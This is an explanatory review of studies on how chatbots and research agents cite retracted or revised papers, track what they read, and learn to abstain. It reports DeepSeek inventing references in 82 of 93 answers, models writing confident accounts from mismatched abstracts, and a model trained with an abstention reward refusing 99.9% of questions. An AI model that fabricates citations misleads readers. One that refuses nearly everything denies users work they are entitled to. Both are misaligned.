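Chatbots wrongly flag valid papers as retracted much more often when the author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 50 of his papers that still stand. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly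 flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by other people called J. Boldt, so the name probably influenced their answers.

### Assessing a paper without mentioning its retraction

A model may not mention a paper's retraction even when it has information about it. In a 2025 study by Thelwall and colleagues, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, and ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers highly.

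The researchers had asked about quality, not retraction, so the lack of any mention of retraction doesn't by itself prove that the model had no information about it. But Thelwall's later test used 161 papers from the same set, and the models in that test mostly failed when asked directly about retraction. Those were different models, but missing information is probably the main explanation.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, got better results with a different kind of question. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each conclusion. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers). Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and pointed out the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used a retracted paper in only one answer, mostly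 because it invented references in 82 of the 93.

*Dead Science Walking* cites this study for the finding that the chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers, but doesn't mention the warnings. A reader who knew the study only from that sentence would think that ChatGPT had done much worse than it did.

### Research products that can search

The main 2026 test of named products is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent ones, and asked nine free tools five questions about each. They first asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, without naming the paper. They then asked the tool to summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why.

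| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper included in an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three products made for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may rely on their own databases, which aren't always synchronised with PubMed or publishers' notices, but they couldn't establish the cause. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong answer out of five was enough to fail, and calling a paper "heavily criticised" didn't count as saying it had been retracted.

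The right-hand column is harder to interpret because a tool got credit for leaving the paper out, whatever the reason. Copilot may have recognised retracted papers or just failed to find them. The answers also varied between attempts, and Consensus's score changed for 19 of 75 questions when the researchers repeated them.

The study appeared in May 2026, but the researchers collected the answers between June and September 2025, when Consensus was changing its retraction data. The zero result may no longer hold for Consensus, and the free versions may have differed from the paid ones.

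Publicity also affects whether a tool notices a retraction. Tay tested one retracted paper that had caused a public controversy and another that was retracted quietly. Ai2 Scholar QA explained the first retraction, probably because other papers discussed it, but summarised the second paper without a warning. The deep research modes of OpenAI and Gemini caught both retractions, since they could find a Retraction Watch post on the open web. Undermind missed the controversial paper's retraction but caught the other, apparently because only the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title it received. Two papers are too few to estimate how often tools miss retractions, but the results show some of the ways it happens.

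ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in October 2026. That month, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked it for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. For a question about the immune system, it offered a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data as the "one authoritative citation". McIntosh and Agrawal chose these two examples to make a point, and there appears to be no count of how often the latest versions of these products recommend retracted papers.

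### Citing one version and describing another

Revisions cause a different problem, because both versions may be legitimate but report different numbers. Suppose a preprint of the invented trelozine trial reports a benefit of 0.8 days a month, and the authors correct this to 0.6 before publication. The journal's version is behind a paywall, so the agent reads the free preprint, but it takes the reference from an index record that gives the journal's DOI. It then cites the journal for 0.8 days, which matches the preprint it read but contradicts the paper it cites.

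OpenAlex's *Attributes* explains that one work can have both a preprint DOI and a published DOI, while the main DOI field holds only one. An agent that checks for a retraction under the preprint's DOI could miss a notice attached to the published paper.

The preprint page for the study by Labenbacher and colleagues shows an earlier abstract, which gives ChatGPT 4's consistency as 97.2%. The same page has instructions to cite the journal article, but the figure calculated from that article's table is 97.3%. The difference is trivial here, but an agent that followed the instructions would attribute the earlier abstract's figures to the published article even if the two versions differed much more.

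Conference abstracts change often, but that is a poor guide to how often preprints change, because a preprint is usually a complete paper.

Gracia's test with corrected EU laws showed that giving a model both versions doesn't solve the problem unless they are labelled to show which is newer. Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. They chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. An agent that retrieves two undated versions of a paper may also report whichever it read last, though nobody has tested this with preprints.

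### When reading the paper helps

Reading the full text is the remedy for many of the errors that come from abstracts and snippets, but it does little for retractions.

| What happened | Does the paper's own text reveal it? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The journal retracted the paper after someone saved this copy | No | A current status lookup |
| The publisher has marked its current copy | Yes, if the mark is in the text the model receives | The current copy |
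| An erratum changed a number in a table | Not in an old copy | The notice, then the table |
| An editor published an expression of concern | Not in an old copy | A status lookup, then the notice |
| The authors posted a new preprint version | Not in the old version | The list of versions, then the newest text |

The second row depends on how the publisher marks the paper. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had titles beginning "RETRACTED:", and when given the full text, the models recognised the retractions in eight of nine answers. Models receive the title as text, but a retraction stamp across the page may be lost when the PDF is converted.

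An agent can rarely learn of a retraction from other papers that cite the retracted one. Mohasel Arjomandi quotes an earlier finding that only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction mention the retraction, so an agent that read 20 such passages could expect to find about one warning.

Full text is more useful once the agent has found a notice. If an erratum corrects one table, the agent needs the paper to see whether its claim depends on that table. The reason for a retraction also matters, because a plagiarised result may still be true and the agent may be able to cite the original. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, 27% were retracted for errors or unreliable results, 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication, according to their notices.

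A paper may be unsound even if a lookup finds nothing. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, told MIT Technology Review that the organization's database isn't comprehensive. The database covers corrections and expressions of concern less fully than retractions. After an empty lookup, an agent can support the claim "No retraction notice found in Crossref on 5 December 2026", but not "This paper has not been retracted".

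### A retraction-aware score

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well a system handles retracted papers:

R = 1 − U / max(1, C),

where C is the number of citations that support a claim and U is the number of those that cite a retracted paper without warning the reader. A report with 40 such citations, two of them to retracted papers with no warning, would score 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. Discussing a retracted paper as part of a field's history doesn't lower the score.

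Because few papers are retracted, a system that never checked for retractions would often score about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The proposal therefore recommends using the score on disputed topics and topics with a history of fraud, where retractions are more common.

Nobody seems to have applied the score to a system, but Yao and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. If each retracted paper a chatbot used counts as one citation, ChatGPT-4o would score about 0.63 and Grok 3 about 0.46. On questions chosen this way, the score separates systems that warn readers from those that don't.

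The score has weaknesses as a target, though. Every citation counts equally, so a report whose main conclusion rests on one retracted trial would still score 0.98 if its other 49 citations were sound. A report with no citations scores a perfect 1. Invented references also raise the score, because they can't have been retracted. If each of DeepSeek's 82 answers with invented references counted as one citation, DeepSeek would score about 0.99, far above the two chatbots that found real papers and often warned readers about them.

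## How can an agent record what it read and decline to go further?

An agent needs a record of the text it received from each source so that it can check whether it has read enough of a paper to make a particular claim. A lookup can show that a journal has retracted the paper, but not how much of it the agent has read. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when the text isn't enough to support the claim. It can fetch more text, make a narrower claim, or abstain, which means declining to state a finding that the text doesn't establish.

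MuninAI, the assistant that Fischer and colleagues released in October 2026, does most of this with an open-weight model and a research group's own collection of papers.

### How MuninAI keeps its records

MuninAI produces a long report in six steps:

1. The model splits the question into sub-questions and stores them in a list. It marks each one open, resolved or unresolvable, so the report can state which ones it couldn't answer.
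2. The model screens about 100 abstracts and keeps any paper that might matter. A useless paper costs one unnecessary reading, but the user would never learn of a useful paper that the model threw out. The software logs a reason for every discard.
3. A reading agent receives the full text of 25 to 30 papers. It must quote the exact sentence that supports each answer or return "not found".
4. The model saves each finding as a note with fixed fields for the claim, value, unit, supporting quotation, reference and sub-question.
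5. Ordinary code compares the values filed under the same sub-question and flags any that disagree.
6. The model writes each section from the original quotations, not from summaries of them. Each citation carries a label showing whether MuninAI had the full text, the abstract or only a snippet.

The fixed fields help with conflicting studies. Suppose one trial of the invented drug trelozine found a reduction of 0.8 migraine days a month and another found 0.2. A model working from free-form notes might discuss the two trials in separate sections and never compare them. With fixed fields, code can detect that both results are about the same sub-question.

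When the reading agent returns without an answer, MuninAI records why.

| What happened | What this shows about the paper | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper, but the answer wasn't there | It probably doesn't contain the answer | Report that, or try another paper |
| Found the file, but couldn't parse it | Nothing | Process the file again |
| The reference matched several papers | Nothing | Ask which one the user means |
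| The paper is outside the part of the collection being searched | Nothing | Widen the search |
| The paper is neither in the collection nor downloadable | Nothing | Log the gap |

Even the first result depends on the software that converts the PDF. If the software lost a table, the agent could return "not found" for a number that is in the paper.

The record is also useless if it describes the wrong paper. Fischer and colleagues note that a model that must supply a DOI but doesn't have one tends to invent a plausible one. If the invented DOI belongs to a real paper, the agent will read that paper and quote it accurately, and no later check will catch the error. MuninAI therefore accepts titles as well as DOIs, and people can use its logs to find any DOI that appeared in neither the user's message nor an earlier result.

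*Affinage* reports a test of a similar mistake, in which its developers gave the model one gene's name with abstracts about a different gene. The model refused in 8 of 18 cases. In the other 10, it wrote an account that was faithful to the abstracts, even though they were about the wrong gene.

### Removing the source paper

Fischer and colleagues tested whether MuninAI abstains when it should. They asked 50 biology questions, each answerable from one paper in the collection, then deleted the papers and asked again. They blocked web access both times so that the system couldn't find the papers elsewhere.

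| Model | Correct with the paper | Of those, abstained without it | Still correct | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 32 of 50 | 28 (88%) | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 of 50 | 24 (89%) | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 50 | 16 (80%) | 2 | 0 |

The scoring software couldn't classify the other two gpt-oss-20b answers.

Without tools, the models correctly answered 34% to 41% of a larger set of 199 such questions, so they could have guessed more often than they did. They abstained on 80% to 89% of the smaller set, which is good evidence that MuninAI's rules restrain guessing, though with so few questions the true abstention rates could differ by 10 points or more.

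An earlier version of MuninAI abstained on only 20% of questions with a missing source. It abstained on 67% after an upgrade that added explicit detection of papers missing from the collection. The upgrade may have included other changes, so the detection may not account for the whole increase.

Fischer and colleagues removed each paper completely in their test. They didn't test what happens when an agent has the abstract but not the body, which is more often the case for research agents. That case is probably harder, because an abstract confirms that the paper is relevant and gives the model something to extrapolate from.

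The researchers also asked the models about 100 papers that don't exist. The two Qwen models refused 98 and 100 times, and gpt-oss-20b refused at least 72 times. No model cited an invented paper as part of the collection. But 13 of Qwen3.8's refusals also cited a real paper, and the researchers read only four of those to see whether the model had offered it as related work or as the answer.

Fischer and colleagues did not evaluate the access labels. Their experiments used single questions with short answers, but the labels appear in long reports, which the researchers did not score. The labels' error rate and their effect on the reports' accuracy are therefore unknown.

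### What a quotation proves

A quotation rule stops an agent from citing a sentence that isn't in the paper, but the agent can still misunderstand the sentence it quotes, which is why MuninAI has a misreading rate of about 9%. Fischer and colleagues report that rate without saying how many answers they checked.

A quotation may also cover only part of a claim, which seems to be much more common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four treatment guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%.

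Most of Opus 5's claims were probably sound. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it. In a report on trelozine, for example, it might write that the drug reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month in 412 adults, but quote only the sentence giving the 0.8-day reduction, so a reader couldn't confirm the number of participants from the quotation.

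A rule that an agent must either quote its source or abstain also needs a check that the quotation supports every part of the claim. Otherwise, the agent can follow the rule by quoting a real sentence and still add details from memory.

### Moving from the abstract to the full text

Reading every paper in full would take a lot of compute, so an agent needs a rule for deciding when the abstract is enough. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in a system that checks whether cited papers support claims. An agent could apply the same rule before writing a claim.

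One model compares the claim with the abstract and returns "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". If the answer is either of the first two, the system stops. Otherwise, it looks for the full text, picks out relevant passages and gives them to a second model:

verdict = *f*ₐ(claim, abstract), if that is "supports" or "contradicts"; otherwise *f*ₚ(claim, passages),

where *f*ₐ is the model that judges abstracts and *f*ₚ is the model that judges passages.

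On 91 test claims, the system settled 61 from the abstract and got 57 of them right. It escalated the other 30. Of those, it correctly changed the verdict on 13, correctly left 9 undecided, gave 7 a wrong verdict and wrongly left 1 undecided.

Its overall micro-F1 score, which here is essentially the percentage of correct verdicts, was 86.7, compared with 82.2 for the best model with only abstracts. The difference is about four claims, so it could be chance. The score may also understate the value of the full text, because the test set pairs each claim with an abstract. If a paper's body settled a claim that its abstract left open, the system could be marked wrong for finding the evidence.

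Sadeghi and colleagues picked GPT-5.4 as the first model because it was cautious. Given only abstracts, it answered "not enough information" for a third of the claims that the abstract supported, and each of those answers leads to an unnecessary look at the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and accepted 34% of the claims for which the abstract was insufficient, so an agent built on it would often stop at the abstract when it should have read on.

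Sadeghi and colleagues found abstracts for 391 of 412 papers (94.9%) and full texts for 333 (80.8%). They had only the abstract for 74 papers and neither for 5. Their full-text coverage is well above *Affinage*'s 46%, partly because a model searches the web for a free copy as a last step. That step found 80 of the 333 full texts, and without it coverage would have been about 61%.

They don't report how many tokens the system uses or what it costs to run. Finding and downloading a full text took a median of 2 seconds, but more than 56 seconds for the slowest 5%. An agent that fetches 30 papers one after another will probably hit at least one that slow.

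Three details would need changing in a research agent:

- The second model gets at most two passages selected from the paper, so a verdict at this stage rests on an extract and should carry that label.
- When the system searches by title, it accepts a result that shares 30% of the cited title's main words. A trial of another drug called "…for the prevention of episodic migraine in adults: a randomised, placebo-controlled trial" would share eight of the nine main words in the trelozine trial's title.
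- The system rejects any document that begins with words such as "erratum" or "retraction notice". This prevents it from mistaking a notice for the paper, but an agent should keep the notice as a warning.

A more serious weakness of the rule itself is that it escalates only when the abstract lacks an answer, so it never checks a claim the abstract supports. If the authors overstated their result in the abstract, the system will accept the overstatement and stop.

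### Which claims each level can carry

An agent can avoid that weakness by considering the type of claim it is checking as well as what the abstract says. Abstracts are usually adequate for a main result but poor on harms and null results, so the agent should read the full text for claims about those, even when the abstract seems to settle them.

| Access level | Claims it can carry | Claims that need more |
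|---|---|---|
| Title | That the study exists, and its topic; a finding only if the title states one, attributed to the title | Any other result |
| Snippet | A complete statement in the snippet, attributed to a search excerpt | That this was the main result; anything that depends on missing words |
| Abstract | The main result, design and sample size, attributed to the abstract | Safety, secondary outcomes, quality of the methods |
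| Extract | Facts that the quoted passages state in full | That the paper has no other evidence on the point |
| Full text | Methods, tables, harms and limitations; that the paper does not report something | That the paper is still current, or that its finding is true |

If the agent has no text from a paper, it shouldn't cite the paper for any finding. It can still offer background knowledge, labeled as such. Ai2's Asta, for instance, marks claims written without relevant passages as "LLM memory", according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026).

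The agent can then handle each claim as follows:

1. **Identify the source.** Match the title, authors and DOI of the text to the paper it plans to cite, and record the version.
2. **Assign the access level** from the text that arrived.
3. **Check the publication status.** Look up retractions and corrections under every DOI the paper has, and record the date. If the journal has retracted the paper, don't use its finding as evidence. If there is a correction, read the notice first.
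4. **Find a quotation** that covers every part of the claim.
5. **Write the claim** if the quotation supports it and the table allows that type of claim at this level. Add the label.
6. **Escalate** if either condition fails. Look for a fuller text, and go back to step 1 with whatever arrives.
7. **Narrow the claim or abstain** if there is no fuller text or the agent has reached its step limit. Record the reason.

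Nobody appears to have tested these steps together, though MuninAI and DeepSciVerify each use some of them.

Suppose the agent wants to write "Trelozine was well tolerated" and has the trial's abstract from an index record. The title, authors and DOI match, and a lookup finds no retraction or correction. The abstract contains the words "generally well tolerated", which cover the whole claim. DeepSciVerify's rule would return "supports" and stop here.

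But this is a claim about safety, so the agent looks for the full text. It fetches the journal's page, and the tool returns a success status, but the page contains only the abstract again, so the access level stays the same. The agent then finds a free copy in a university repository, confirms that it is the published version, and reads that 13% of participants stopped taking trelozine because of side effects, compared with 4% on placebo. It replaces the original claim with those figures, labelled "full text".

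If there were no free copy, the agent could write, "The abstract describes trelozine as generally well tolerated, but I could not access the full text, so I don't know how many people stopped taking it." This sentence is less satisfying, but a doctor who reads it will know what to look up.

### Instructions and code

A developer can put such rules in the model's prompt or enforce them with software. *Dr.Credit* and *SearchSwarm* have sensible citation rules, but both put them in the prompt, which a model can ignore.

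Fischer and colleagues tried to control how many tool calls MuninAI made, using both prompts and a limit in the code. Prompting the model to investigate more thoroughly raised the median number of calls from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy. The effect of a second change to the prompt reversed within two runs. Limiting the model to 30 calls in the code cut the maximum from 43 to 31 and left the answers about as well grounded. These experiments concerned tool use, so they don't show that prompts fail equally often at controlling citations.

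Code can reliably enforce any rule that it can check by comparing text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes software that keeps a quotation only if it appears as one continuous passage in the cited text and has at least two words and eight characters. The software stops any assertion that has no valid quotation, and no model can override that decision.

A two-word quotation proves very little, so the same system has a second model confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Code rejects the claim if either confirmation is missing, but it cannot guarantee that the confirmations are correct.

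Labels have the same limit. The system in *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (2026) produces a report only after software verifies that the draft includes notes on the limits of its evidence. As described, the software checks only that the notes are present, so vague or wrong notes could pass. An access label would be more trustworthy if code assigned it from the trace and the model couldn't edit it.

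Some rules still have to go in the prompt, because only a model can judge whether "0.8 fewer days" justifies "substantially better". Singha Roy and colleagues' calibration instructions helped, especially when combined with the full documents.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain, but the usual training for search agents discourages this. It rewards correct answers and gives nothing for wrong answers or abstentions, so guessing never lowers the reward. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this kind of reward. When they deleted the evidence for a question, the model abstained 47% of the time before training and between 3% and 14% of the time after it.

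They then tried a different set of rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after retrieving the evidence | 1 |
| Answers correctly without retrieving it | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence has been deleted | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence exists | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | −0.1 |

The second row addresses the problem that a correct guess looks like reading, since the guess now earns a quarter as much. The last row determines how sure the model should be before answering. If it has the evidence and its answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering beats abstaining when

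*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > λ/(1 + λ),

where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ at 0.1, the model should answer whenever it is more than about 9% sure. That is far too low for a medical report. A threshold of 80% would need a penalty of 4.

The new training, which also included examples of careful searching, raised the abstention rate to 37.6% on questions whose evidence had been deleted, still below the untrained model's 49.2% in the same comparison. The trained model also abstained on 27.8% of questions when the evidence was available, so it only partly distinguished the two cases. Its answers were correct more often, at 47.1% compared with 41.1%. Giving guesses full reward changed most results little in a single run, so the value of reducing that reward is unproven.

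Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, rewarded abstention more on questions that the model usually got wrong. Per 1,000 questions, correct answers fell from about 552 to 529, while wrong answers fell from about 436 to 279. For most research reports, avoiding more than 150 wrong answers is worth losing about 23 correct ones.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a model with a cruder reward, a fixed 0.05 for abstaining, without first showing it examples of good searches. Even this small reward led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions.

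Their method may also be the wrong training for a research agent, because it links abstention to how hard a question is for the model, not to whether the retrieved text contains the answer. When Yang and colleagues tested the resulting model on questions with deleted evidence, it never abstained. They may have prompted it differently, but the result suggests that a model can learn to skip hard questions without learning to notice missing evidence.

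These experiments used small models and questions with short answers. Larger models have improved in ways that don't depend on these methods. *Affinage*'s developers gave Claude models the abstracts for 20 genes whose function the literature doesn't establish. Opus 4.5 still wrote an account of 19 of them, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each did so for only one. A developer should repeat any abstention test after changing models.

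### What the rules cost

An agent that abstains more will sometimes withhold an answer it could have found. In the 50-question test, MuninAI abstained on 30% to 42% of questions even when the source paper was in its collection. It did much better when it could also search the web. With web access, the two Qwen models abstained on only 7% to 8% of the larger set of 199 questions, though gpt-oss-20b still abstained on 34%.

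Abstention works badly without a way to get more text. When Fischer and colleagues gave the Qwen models five abstracts per question and no tools, the models declined to answer 75% and 50% of the time. Their accuracy was 13% and 21%, compared with 34% and 39% when they answered from memory with no documents. The abstracts made the models more likely to decline but often didn't contain the answer.

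Reading also takes time. Qwen3.6 took 67 seconds per question in MuninAI and 16 seconds without tools. A long report takes several minutes. Reading 25 to 30 papers in full means processing roughly 375,000 to 1 million tokens, based on Fischer and colleagues' figures for paper length.

Checking every claim before publication would produce false alarms. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a ledger that lists each claim with its evidence, a verdict and a flag for the author. It flagged 1,270 of 1,435 claims that the evidence contradicted, didn't establish or only partly supported. It also flagged 295 of 900 sound claims. At those rates, an author checking a report with 90 sound claims and 10 faulty ones could expect to catch about nine of the faulty claims and recheck about 30 sound ones unnecessarily.

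### Do readers use the labels?

No published study appears to have tested whether labels such as "abstract only", which Elicit already shows, change how much readers trust a claim. The closest evidence is about citations in general. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that readers often treat a citation as proof, so its presence alone can give them false confidence.

If readers react to labels the same way, they may overlook an "abstract" label and trust the link as much as before. They may also trust a "full text" label too much, since an agent can misread a paper even when it has the whole text. A label beside each of 100 citations would be particularly easy to ignore.

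Wording such as "according to the abstract" is harder to miss than a short label because it is part of the sentence, but repeating it makes a long report tedious. A developer could have the agent use that wording for the claims that matter most to the conclusion, use short labels for the rest, and state at the top how many of the cited papers it read in full.
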